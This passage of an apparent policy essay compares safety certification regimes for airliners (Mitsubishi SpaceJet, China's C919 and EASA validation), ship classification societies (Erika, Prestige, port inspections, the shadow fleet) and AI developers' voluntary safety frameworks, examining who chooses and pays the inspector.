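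This formula does not fit a type certificate well, because certification is mainly a fixed cost and hardly changes the cost of building each additional aircraft. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that the strategy can also work with fixed costs, even when the firm's own costs rise by at least as much as its rivals'. Suppose that, before fixed costs, a market yields 100 to a single firm but only 44 each to two. With a fixed cost of 30, two firms can survive, and each earns 14. If a rule raises the fixed cost to 45 for both, the second firm would lose 1, so it stays out. The first firm then earns 55, which is 41 more than before, even though its own costs rose by 15.

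Companies have sometimes sought such rules. Hviid and Olczak cite earlier research showing that American makers of brand-name drugs lobbied in the 1970s for regulation that would disadvantage cheaper generic versions. But a motive does not prove that an industry's rules came from lobbying, and the SpaceJet case contains no evidence that established manufacturers made certification harder to keep Mitsubishi out. In the case of the MAX, Boeing lobbied for exceptions for its own aircraft rather than for harder certification. The two models also leave out accidents, and a standard that prevents crashes can be worth having even if it also protects incumbents.

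Lighter rules for newcomers could let an entrant gain by skipping assurance that its rival pays for, and the incumbent would have good reason to demand the same relief. The incumbent could also put a risky project into a new subsidiary that qualifies as an entrant. A very small entrant would take few sales, so the pressure on incumbents might stay weak for a while. But its passengers would still face the extra risk, and it would have a reason to stay small enough to keep the exemption.

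Inexperienced manufacturers are also more likely to need careful checking. Mitsubishi had already flown its aircraft when it found that the equipment layout and wiring did not meet the latest standards. An exemption could have saved years, but airlines would have flown the older layout. Even an exemption would not have helped Mitsubishi much, because its main customers were American and the FAA would still have had to approve the aircraft.

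Lighter rules are easier to defend when they depend on how dangerous the product is. A regulator can reasonably require less evidence for a two-seat aircraft than for an airliner, whoever makes it. Revenue thresholds in AI law instead depend on the developer's size, which is a poor guide to risk if a small company can build a dangerous model.

### Lowering the cost of meeting the same standard

Governments can instead make it cheaper to produce the required evidence. METI wants Japanese companies to share expensive test facilities, because the country would spend far more if each built its own. It proposes to choose facilities partly by how many companies would use them, how often, and whether a foreign facility would do. It also says that cheaper development must not weaken safety standards. METI's first review, *産業構造審議会 製造産業分科会 航空機宇宙産業小委員会 中間整理* (2023), recommends making more use of the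 equipment left over from the SpaceJet, and Mitsubishi has offered to discuss opening its test facilities in Aichi prefecture to the rest of the industry.

If shared facilities saved an entrant 300 million of the 1.5 billion dollars, its cost spread over 300 aircraft would fall from 5 million to 4 million dollars each. A rival that sold 3,000 aircraft and received no help would pay 0.5 million each. The saving is worthwhile, but the entrant would still pay eight times as much per aircraft.

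Early guidance could save more time, since redesign caused most of Mitsubishi's delay. An authority could insist on an agreed certification plan before a new company starts production, and explain which kinds of evidence newcomers usually get wrong. This would not replace experience within the company. MLIT was already talking to the FAA two years before Mitsubishi applied, and the project still went wrong. METI's first review concludes that Japan needed an international team with people who had recently certified an airliner. Mitsubishi recommends regularly sending staff to foreign manufacturers and regulators. Officials who helped plan the evidence may be reluctant to reject it later, so different officials should make the final findings.

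Scaled fees would help less. If an authority waived a 40 million dollar fee for certifying an airliner, a new entrant that sold 300 aircraft would save only about 130,000 dollars on each. Collecting the fee as each aircraft is delivered would at least spare the entrant from paying before it had any sales. Scaled fees would help small companies that make simple products more, because fees are probably a larger part of their costs.

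Japan's government now plans to share much more of the financial risk. It gave about 50 billion yen towards the SpaceJet's underlying technology and left Mitsubishi to pay for developing and building the aircraft. According to AirData News' *Japan will develop next generation airliner after failure of SpaceJet program*, several manufacturers would develop the next airliner together for service around 2035, with support of at least 5 trillion yen, about 100 times as much. The subsidy would not change the safety standard, but foreign competitors could fairly object that it favours Japanese companies. It would also give the government a large financial interest in whether its own aviation authority certifies the aircraft.

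## China's C919, certified at home without FAA or EASA approval

Japanese airlines had ordered at most 57 SpaceJets, too few to support the aircraft without foreign sales. China's market is much larger, and the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) has been selling its C919 there without Western approval. The C919 seats 158 to 192 passengers and competes with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued its type certificate in September 2022 and approved production that November (Lim, 2024, *China's homegrown 737 competitor has to wait a while*). COMAC therefore had to satisfy the CAAC before it could sell the aircraft, but no other authority has finished checking the CAAC's work.

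China Eastern Airlines received the first C919 in December 2022 and began passenger flights on 28 May 2023. By the end of September 2026 COMAC had delivered 43 aircraft, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China Eastern had 17, China Southern 13, Air China 12 and COMAC Express one. Airlines used them on 125 domestic routes, and each aircraft averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 3.7 for the A320.

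On 12 August 2026 Air China opened the C919's first international route, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. The route is weaker evidence of foreign trust than it may seem, because the Chicago Convention does not require Mongolia to approve the design of a visiting Chinese-registered aircraft.

### Engine licences are a separate problem

COMAC has delivered far fewer aircraft than it planned. It aimed for 50 in 2025 and raised the target to 75, but delivered 15, according to Up in the Sky's *Komt concurrent van Airbus en Boeing naar Europa?* (2026). It planned 28 for 2026 but will probably deliver about 15 again. After September it delivered none for almost two months, until China Eastern received the 44th aircraft on 26 November.

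The main cause seems to be a shortage of engines. The C919 uses the LEAP-1C, made by CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. COMAC must ask the American government to approve engine exports case by case, according to an unnamed source in Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting. Another source described finished airframes without engines at the Shanghai factory. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped engine exports to China for several weeks during a tariff dispute.

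An export licence is a decision about trade and security, not the C919's safety, so the low deliveries do not show that the aircraft has failed a safety review. But export licensing and safety certification could become connected if COMAC replaces the LEAP with the CJ-1000A, an engine that China is still testing. EASA would not automatically accept a Chinese certificate for that engine either, so COMAC would need further European approval to sell a C919 with it.

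### What the EU–China agreement promises

The CAAC certified the C919 against CCAR-25, China's rules for large airliners (New Atlas' *Battery-only 19-seater puts China in the electric airliner race*). That certificate allows COMAC to sell the aircraft to Chinese airlines. A European airline cannot operate it until EASA approves the design, although an aviation safety agreement between the EU and China has been in force since 1 September 2020, according to EASA.

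As in the US–EU agreement, the annexes set how far each side must accept the other's findings. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Agreement on Civil Aviation Safety* (2018) treats European and Chinese approvals differently:

| Approval | European approval used in China | Chinese approval used in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for a new design | Validation | Validation |
| Major change that does not count as significant | Automatic acceptance | Validation |
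| Another company's modification, if not significant | Paperwork check, three to five weeks | Validation |
| Minor change | Automatic acceptance | Automatic acceptance |

EASA and the CAAC both validate each other's new airliners, but they need not do the same amount of work. Under the agreement, the two authorities will rely on each other to different degrees during a transitional period that has no set end date. EASA bases its level of scrutiny partly on the CAAC's experience and partly on its own earlier validations of Chinese products. It also gives the CAAC's methods special scrutiny for the first product in a category. EASA has not certified COMAC's earlier regional jet, so the C919 is probably the first Chinese airliner to get this special scrutiny.

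In answers to questions from industry, EASA (2021) said that it would not automatically accept the C919's Chinese certificate, and that it would rely more on the CAAC as the CAAC built a record of successful certifications. A Chinese company also cannot normally bypass the CAAC by asking EASA to approve it directly as a design organisation.

COMAC has some protection against unfair treatment. As with American aircraft, EASA must apply the airworthiness standards that were in force when the manufacturer applied at home. When EASA sets special conditions or grants exemptions, it may not demand more than it would of a similar European product. It must also use Chinese tests and evaluations as far as practicable. China can take disputes to a joint committee.

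The agreement therefore gives COMAC a procedure for obtaining approval, and its early steps are deliberately slow. EASA checks the CAAC's work to learn whether it can rely on the CAAC, so the first applicant faces the delay of building trust that later Chinese applicants will also benefit from.

### The ARJ21 and the FAA

COMAC had hoped to earn American trust with the ARJ21, a regional jet with 78 to 90 seats that it now sells as the C909. The CAAC certified it at the end of 2014. In a "shadow certification" programme, the FAA observed the CAAC's work to judge whether the CAAC could assess such an aircraft. FlightGlobal reported shortly before the programme began that COMAC could apply for an American certificate if the CAAC passed.

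The shadow programme ended in early 2015 after the two authorities disagreed over technical and bureaucratic matters. People close to COMAC told Govindasamy and Miller of Reuters that the FAA was too rigid and had delayed partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through the programme, and that COMAC planned a modified version to meet American standards. A Chinese official and people close to the FAA said that the two authorities were still working on the open issues.

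Delay is another, more ordinary explanation. According to a press report copied into the forum thread *COMAC C919*, COMAC officials said the ARJ21 ran so late that the FAA required design changes to meet newer safety rules. This can happen to any design that runs late. If this account is right, the ARJ21 met an older version of the standards, which does not imply that the CAAC reviewed it carelessly.

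The FAA has never published a verdict on the CAAC's work. It referred a journalist's question about the aircraft's status to the Chinese government, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe*. The lack of an agreement was not the obstacle, since the two countries made a commitment on certification in 2005 and detailed procedures followed in 2017, according to Lynch (2017) in *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation*.

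COMAC seems to have chosen to seek certification for the C919 in Europe rather than the United States. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* cites aviation media reports indicating that COMAC has not applied for an FAA certificate. The FAA has therefore not rejected the C919, and the lack of an FAA certificate is not evidence about the aircraft's safety.

### EASA's validation of the C919

It is unclear when EASA's work formally began. Luc Tytgat, then its acting head, said in March 2024 that COMAC had first sought approval in 2019, paused during the pandemic and restarted in November 2023. But in April 2025, ch-aviation reported that his successor, Florian Guillermet, had said COMAC had not yet formally applied. The two men may have been referring to different steps, such as technical talks and a complete application. COMAC wanted the work finished by 2026, but Tytgat said the aircraft was too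 new for EASA to know how hard that would be.

Guillermet gave the only official estimate in the same month. He told a French magazine that EASA could not certify the C919 in 2025 and expected to do so "within three to six years", Jennings and Xu report in *China’s C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended*. Certification would then come between 2028 and 2031, about five and a half to eight and a half years after the Chinese certificate. EASA still had to validate the design and its components and fly the aircraft. Guillermet also said he had no doubt that COMAC would succeed.

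Most of what is known about the flight tests comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the South China Morning Post. Other outlets have repeated its reports without independently confirming them. According to these sources, two EASA pilots flew a C919 from Shanghai's Pudong airport in November 2025. One source said that EASA had found the aircraft safe apart from some early problems. Another said that the software the crew uses to interact with the aircraft needed small corrections, but that the hardware had no defects.

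In April 2026 the newspaper's sources described a much larger effort, according to a summary by Air Data News. They said EASA's pilots and technicians were in Shanghai almost permanently, and the agency had asked for more test flights. COMAC and Chinese airlines were also giving EASA operating, maintenance and inspection records from aircraft in service.

These records should soon include the first heavy maintenance checks. In *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*, Chen (2026) reports that China Southern announced it had finished one at the end of May, after three weeks and 6,000 hours of labour. Mechanics disconnected some components from the fuselage to test them. Such inspections can show wear and corrosion that a test aircraft might not develop in time.

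On 20 July 2026, two unnamed sources said that EASA's pilots had found "no major hardware risks" and were finishing their flights, which had included deliberate spins and stalls. This is the most encouraging report so far, but the sources warned that certification was not imminent (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). Flight tests belong to the third of EASA's four certification stages. In the fourth, EASA reviews overall compliance and closes any open findings before it issues a certificate, according to Aviation A2Z. EASA has not announced a date earlier than Guillermet's.

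### Is the standard lower, untrusted or unwelcome?

The long wait could mean that the CAAC required less than EASA would have. It could also mean that the CAAC's work was as good but EASA does not yet know it well enough to rely on it, or that Europe is protecting Airbus. More than one of these explanations could be true.

The best reason to suspect a lower standard is the CAAC's closeness to COMAC. In October 2026, when deliveries had stopped, the head of the CAAC visited the company and promised it comprehensive support, according to a CAAC memo that the South China Morning Post saw. The CAAC has also arranged for airline pilots to help with the European tests. An authority that wants a national project to succeed may find it hard to reject its evidence. But a motive doesn't show that the CAAC lowered its standard, and the FAA has also sided with Boeing against its own engineers.

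The favourable reports from the flight tests suggest that the C919 has no serious handling weaknesses, but they are much weaker evidence of how well engineers classified possible failures or checked the software. The 737 MAX also flew well in most conditions, and its fatal flaw was in how it responded when one sensor failed. To find a similar flaw in the C919, EASA would have to read the safety analyses behind the Chinese certificate.

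The C919's service record is also too short to settle the question. The fleet averaged about 37 aircraft, each flying 6.5 hours a day, for a total of roughly 65,000 hours in the first nine months of 2026. Western standards were based on a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. An aircraft with ten times that accident rate would still have about an even chance of flying 65,000 hours without a serious accident.

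The agreement supports the second explanation, that EASA does not yet trust the CAAC enough. The two sides provided for unequal reliance and for extra scrutiny of the first aircraft before EASA had seen much of the C919. Guillermet's estimate also fits, because it implies that EASA would take about four and a half to seven and a half years from COMAC's restart in November 2023. Aviación al Día (2025) gives five to eight years as typical for certifying an airliner. EASA's timeline is therefore normal for a full certification but slow for a validation, so EASA is probably repeating much more of the CAAC's work than it would of the FAA's.

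ChinaTravelNews prefers the third explanation and calls the timeline a "strategic buffer" for Europe. Europe has an interest in protecting Airbus. But the same article gives projected output of 18 C919s a year, compared with 448 Boeing 737 MAXs and 654 Airbus A320neos. The C919 would make up less than 2% of the combined output, and most of those planes would go to Chinese airlines. In early 2024, no European airline had asked EASA to hurry so that it could order the C919. Europe might still want to delay a competitor before it grows, but the length of the process does not show that it is doing so.

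EASA's list of findings would be the most useful evidence. If EASA required major design changes for faults that already violated Chinese rules, the CAAC had missed those faults or let them pass. If EASA asked many questions but changed little, the Chinese review was probably sound and EASA was learning to trust it. Protectionism would be more likely if EASA demanded proof that it had not required from Airbus for a similar feature, or raised new objections whenever COMAC answered the old ones. A formal Chinese complaint to the joint committee would help outsiders only if it identified specific demands.

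If the C919's review goes well and EASA then examines the next similar Chinese airliner less closely, distrust explains the delay better than protectionism does. If EASA examines that aircraft just as closely without a technical reason, the Chinese complaint becomes more plausible. Outsiders may have trouble judging either case because the agreement keeps companies' proprietary data confidential.

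On present evidence, distrust of an unfamiliar authority best explains the delay in foreign approval of the C919. China may have applied a lower standard, but its certificate alone does not show that it did, since every new certifying authority must at some point approve an aircraft that no foreign authority has yet checked.

### Countries that accept Chinese certificates

COMAC can also sell to countries that do not require Western approval. Airlines in Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos fly the C909, and their regulators accept Chinese certification, according to AviTrader, a trade publication. The head of Nigeria's aviation authority said in September 2025 that it was considering certifying the larger C919, as Nigerian airlines were expanding and relations with China were growing closer.

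This is not necessarily less careful than what these countries do when their airlines buy from Boeing. A small authority cannot repeat an airliner's certification, so it has to rely on a larger authority. But EASA has usually examined a Boeing after the FAA, while a Chinese design may have had no second examination. Passengers in Laos benefit from EASA's review of a Boeing without paying for it, but for the C909 they depend on the CAAC unless their own authority does more than accept its certificate.

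The importing country's choice also affects competition. In Vietnam, COMAC can sell an aircraft reviewed by one authority in competition with Airbus aircraft reviewed by several. Airbus needs those approvals for its other markets, so it saves nothing if only one country requires fewer. But if many large markets accepted a single certificate, manufacturers would have less reason to seek a second.

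Business Recorder reported in April 2025 that most countries require their airlines to use types approved by a major regulator such as EASA or the FAA. Airlines and leasing companies outside China also said they wanted European validation before considering the C919. Leasing companies have a particular reason to want it, because an aircraft that few countries accept is harder to lease again when a customer returns it.

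Malaysia Airlines does not reject the C919. Bryan Foong, who runs the airline business of its parent group, calls Western certification the "preferred milestone" before the airline considers the aircraft and sees possible opportunities in 2035 or later (Chen (2026), in *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar*). He wants a certificate that Malaysia and the other countries his airline flies to will accept, and many of them rely on EASA and the FAA. Chinese approval would therefore be of limited use to the airline even if Malaysia's own authority accepted it.

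### How large must the home market be?

A manufacturer can do without foreign approval if its profit on domestic sales covers the cost of developing the aircraft. COMAC's costs are not reliably known, but estimates for Boeing are a rough guide. They put the cost of developing a new single-aisle aircraft at about $10 billion and the profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million. At that profit, a manufacturer would have to sell about 670 to 830 aircraft to recover $10 billion, before interest.

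Japan's 57 orders would have covered about 7 or 8% of that number. China could probably buy enough aircraft. In 2010, testimony to the USCC, the US commission on economic and security relations with China, cited a Boeing forecast that Chinese demand for large airliners would reach $400 billion by 2028. At an average of $100 million each, that is 4,000 aircraft, and COMAC would need about a fifth of them. The forecast is old and includes larger aircraft than the C919, but it shows why certifying an airliner for domestic use can make sense in China but could not in Japan.

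COMAC is short of aircraft to sell. At 15 a year, it would take 53 years to deliver 800. At 75 a year, a target it has abandoned, it would take almost 11. A state-owned company can lose money for longer than a private one, and state-owned airlines may buy the C919 partly because the government wants them to. COMAC therefore does not need a home market that is profitable in the usual sense to do without EASA approval.

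European approval would add few sales for COMAC while engine supply limits production, because each aircraft sold in Europe is one that a Chinese airline does not get. If COMAC could build more aircraft, it would have a reason to seek approval. For example, if validation cost 300 million dollars and each foreign sale earned 12.5 million, COMAC would need only 24 additional sales to recover the expense.

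COMAC has spent years on a European review it does not need for its current sales. It may want to export later, or may value the recognition itself. Either way, EASA has some influence over how COMAC produces its certification evidence, but it would lose most of that influence if COMAC and the Chinese government decided that the home market and a few friendly countries were enough.

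## Ship classification, where owners choose their certifier

COMAC had to satisfy China's own aviation authority before it could sell the C919, but shipowners have more choice. An owner can choose from many countries in which to register a ship, and the chosen country, or flag state, is responsible for ensuring that the ship meets international safety conventions. The owner also chooses a classification society, a private organisation that writes technical rules for hulls and machinery, inspects ships and certifies that they comply.

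*Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how this works at the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), one of the leading societies. ABS does a thorough special survey every five years, an intermediate survey halfway through and a lighter survey every year. In a single visit, paid for by the owner, it usually checks the ship against its own rules and, on behalf of the flag state, against the conventions.

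The main conventions apply to ships of nearly every flag, so owners face much the same written rules. But unlike Boeing and Airbus, they can choose who checks their compliance.

### What an owner gains by moving

Suppose a tanker needs 2 million dollars' worth of new steel (the figures are invented). Its classification society requires the repair now, but another would let the ship sail for a few more years without it. Switching would cost the owner 200,000 dollars in surveys and fees, leaving him 1.8 million dollars better off for the time being. If he switches, the strict society loses a customer and the tanker sails with the same corroded steel. A surveyor who knows this has a reason to be lenient even if the owner never threatens to leave.

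Classification societies compete for owners. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* promises a "fast and simple process" to owners who switch, and ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs* offers a free preliminary survey of older ships. But neither society takes every ship, and a society with a good reputation can lose more from one bad ship than it earns in fees. Lloyd's Register asks about past detentions and how often the ship has changed society, and at ABS the chief surveyor must approve large ships over 20 years old.

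### The Erika

The Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975, suffered a structural failure in the Bay of Biscay on 11 December 1999 while carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It sank the next day, and the oil reached several hundred kilometres of French coast. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship.

According to ITIC, a marine liability insurer, experts appointed by the French courts concluded that severe corrosion in the ballast tanks had made the loss inevitable, and that RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion in its 1999 surveys. RINA's internal inquiry instead pointed to a small crack or leak low in the hull, and RINA believed it had acted correctly. But MarineLink reported that RINA had not gathered information on eight sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems.

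In 2012 France's highest court upheld criminal convictions of RINA, the oil company Total and the heads of the companies that owned and managed the Erika. A summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, shows that Total had its own procedure for checking tankers before hiring them. Done properly, the check would have revealed that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms. The courts awarded 203.8 million euros in damages, including 4.3 million for purely ecological harm (IOPC Funds (2019)).

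Four societies had classed the Erika at different times. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reports that German ships' officers complained that changing society was too easy and that many shipping companies did nothing about safety unless they risked losing their class certificate. The ship's history fits the complaint. But ships also change society for ordinary reasons, such as a sale, so while the Erika is good evidence of a poor survey, it is weaker evidence that an owner sought one out.

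### The Prestige

The Prestige, a Bahamian-flagged tanker, broke open off Spain on 13 November 2002 and sank six days later. ABS had classed it since its launch in 1976, so a change of classification society cannot explain the loss.

Spain sued ABS in New York over damage that it estimated at more than £390 million, according to IOPC Funds. ABS had passed the ship after repairs in May 2001. Its headquarters renewed the certificate based on a summary of the steel-thickness measurements, before it had the full report. Spain also pointed to two earlier events. ABS did not follow a surveyor's 1998 recommendation to downgrade some ballast tanks so that they would be inspected yearly, and in 2000 supervisors in Dubai failed to back a surveyor in a dispute with the ship's operators. The evidence does not show why the supervisors did this, though one would expect them to treat a paying customer that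 way.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for ABS in Spain's lawsuit in 2012. Spain had conceded that negligence alone would not be enough, and the court found no evidence that ABS had been reckless. It did not decide whether a classification society owes a coastal state any duty of care. The ruling therefore does not establish that the surveys were good. A society's legal risk also depends heavily on which court hears the case.

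According to the judgment, ABS proposed stricter surveys of older tankers in February 2000, between the two accidents, and called them immediately necessary. The other leading societies rejected some of the proposals, weakened others and delayed the rest, and ABS did not adopt any of them on its own. A rule requiring two surveyors took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after a special survey of the Prestige at which no more than one surveyor had been present at a time. ABS also announced a review of its 900 oldest ships but never meaningfully carried it out.

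The judgment does not give ABS's reasons for waiting. But a society that tightened its rules alone could expect to lose old tankers to its rivals, just as the firm that assures alone loses sales in the two-firm example. It is also unclear whether the proposals would have saved the Prestige, because the proposal on yearly tank inspections did not cover the type of tank where Spain said the failure occurred.

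### Making it harder to leave

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) tries to stop owners from escaping repairs by switching societies. Under IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), the new society must ask the old one for a list of overdue surveys and repairs, and the old society must send it within two working days. If the ship is at least 15 years old, the old society must see all overdue work completed before the new one can issue even an interim certificate. For a younger ship, the new society can oversee the work, but to the old society's specification. IACS revised the procedure again in November 2024 (IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025)).

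If the $2 million steel repair in the example is overdue, the owner no longer saves anything by moving to another society. But if the repair is due next year, the ship can move at once, and the new society will judge whether the repair is good enough. An owner who expects a difficult survey can also leave before the old society has found anything. Lloyd's Register reduces this risk by giving ships of 20 years or more a full special survey on entry.

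The procedure binds only societies that submit to checks under IACS's quality scheme. An owner can still switch to a society outside the scheme, and a strict transfer rule makes that more attractive.

### Inspection by the countries that ships visit

A port state can inspect a foreign ship whatever flag and society its owner has chosen, much as EASA re-examines parts of a Boeing. The 27 active members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), nearly all European, coordinate these inspections. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688 (4.18%). Members also banned 19 ships from their ports, usually for repeated detentions or for failing to go to an agreed repair yard.

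Detention gets a bad ship repaired but deters owners only weakly. In the example, a detained owner would pay the 2 million for steel and perhaps lose another 500,000 in earnings. An owner who ignored the risk of an accident would gain by postponing the repair unless the chance of detention was above 80%. A ban is a much stronger threat, because the owner loses access to a whole market.

The yearly figures do not show that inspection has made ships safer. The detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and deficiencies rose from about 2.2 to 3.1 per inspection. Paris MoU considers the higher detention rate a possible sign of falling standards, but inspectors pick risky ships, so better targeting would also raise the rate. Comparing the same ship before and after an inspection is also inadequate, because a ship with an unusually bad result will often do better next time by chance.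 A fairer test would select some ships for inspection at random and compare their later deficiencies and accidents with those of similar ships that were not inspected.

It is also hard to tell whether substandard ships have moved to ports with weaker inspections. The Black Sea countries' inspection regime recorded a detention rate of 9.07% in 2025, more than twice the Paris rate, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Substandard ships may have gone there to avoid stricter inspectors, but older local fleets or tougher inspections could also explain the rate. To show that ships moved, researchers would have to track individual ships after one region tightened its inspections. Evidence of avoidance at sea is more direct, since the Paris MoU reports that ships operating outside normal oversight pass through its members' waters without calling at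 their ports.

### Published records for flags and societies

The Paris MoU publishes how each flag and classification society performs over three years, and uses the results to calculate each ship's risk profile, as Hansa notes. An owner who picks a poorly performing flag or society can therefore expect more inspections. This reduces the benefit of choosing a lenient one, even for a ship that has never been caught.

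For flags, Paris MoU treats a 7% detention rate as acceptable and allows for chance. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*).

Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections in 2023–2025, when the limit for that many inspections was 15. To reach the white list, a flag's detention rate must be below 7% by a similar margin. Panama is on the list with 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, a rate of 5.9%. That is well above the average for all ships, so the white list does not set a high standard.

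The record for societies counts only detentions for which the society bears some responsibility.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions linked to the society | Rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Small societies grouped as "Other" | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | Low |

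The differences are too large to be due to chance, but they partly reflect which ships each society accepts. A society can improve its record by surveying more strictly or by turning old ships away, and those ships may then go to a laxer society.

Still, societies with a high rating account for about 93% of the inspections in the full table, which counts some inspections under more than one society. Most owners who use Paris MoU ports have therefore not chosen the most lenient certifier they could find. One reason to choose a highly rated society is that its ships are inspected less often, and another is probably that customers like Total check tankers before hiring them. Lloyd's Register advertises its position in the Paris ranking to owners, so the published record lets a society use its strictness to attract customers.

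### EU recognition and penalties

The EU regulates the societies directly. Under Regulation 391/2009 and a companion directive, member states may delegate inspections of ships flying their flags only to societies that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission reassesses each recognised society at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the regulated work, or withdraw its recognition.

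No single owner's fees are worth that risk, which gives a surveyor's superiors a reason to support an unpopular finding. IACS notes in its procedure that the regulation also requires a society taking on a transferred ship to give the flag state three working days to issue instructions before certifying the ship. But a society that works only for flags outside the EU does not need recognition.

### Tankers under false and lax flags

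Some owners avoid most of these checks. The shadow fleet consists mainly of ageing, poorly insured tankers that carry sanctioned oil. It had about 200 ships before Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022. In August 2025 the shipbroker BRS estimated that the fleet had 1,140 oil tankers, over 18% of the world's tanker fleet, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026).

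Many of these ships change flag repeatedly. The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026) follows one tanker through the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, St Kitts and Nevis, Mongolia, Gabon, Djibouti and finally Russia. The tanker also flew the flag of Benin, where it was never registered. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) points out that a false flag leaves a ship without a flag state to supervise it and voids its insurance.

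The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, had identified 587 ships under false flags by November 2026, 11% more than in April (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Among ships in the Russian trade, however, the number has fallen. The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026) reports that CREA counted 101 in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026.

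That fall does not mean the ships came back under stricter supervision. Barbados and Palau removed sanctioned shadow ships from their registries, and Panama removed almost two-thirds of its own. European navies then began boarding falsely flagged ships, as international law allows. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 tankers moved to the Russian flag, and 56% of them had previously flown a false one. The timing suggests that they were responding to enforcement. Only six ships switched to Russia in November 2025, but Insurance Journal reported that at least 26 did so in about six weeks from the start of December, most of them after the United States seized a tanker off Venezuela.

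These owners' moves show how quickly a ship can find another registry when one becomes stricter. The owners were mainly escaping sanctions, however, so we cannot tell from their moves how many others would change flag to avoid a repair.

### When the inspected company picks the inspector

An inspector has a commercial reason to be lenient when the company it inspects both pays it and can replace it, as an AI developer could with an auditor it hires under American state laws or the White House Accord. Airbus also pays EASA's fees, but EASA does not have the same incentive because Airbus cannot take its application to a more lenient authority. Professional pride and fear of a scandal discourage leniency, but the sinkings of the Erika and the Prestige suggest that they are not reliable enough.

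Someone the company did not choose must therefore check some of the same products and publish any failures with the original inspector's name. The inspector must also stand to lose more from a lenient finding than the customer is worth. If the company changes inspectors, the old findings should stay with the product, including those whose deadlines have not passed. As with foreign approval of aircraft, the outside check restrains only companies that need the checker's market, so a European ban has little effect on the owner of a tanker that never calls at a European port.

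## AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks and their competitor clauses

Shipowners can choose who inspects their ships, but developers of frontier AI can also write the rules, in safety frameworks that set out the tests and safeguards their models need at each level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best test of whether such promises survive competition. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the two companies dominate progress at the frontier, and both of their frameworks include clauses about competitors. Both companies also held back training in 2026, although their rivals were not required to do the same.

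### Who judges a model and who can change the rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names several capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

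Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must seek an outside review only if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. This is better than letting the inspected company choose its reviewers alone, as a shipowner does, but the reviewers can only publish comments and can't stop a model.

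OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a research model and another before its release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

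Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who does the work a safety framework requires. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's board can amend the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas Boeing cannot amend the airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes. The board must consult the trust first, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews.

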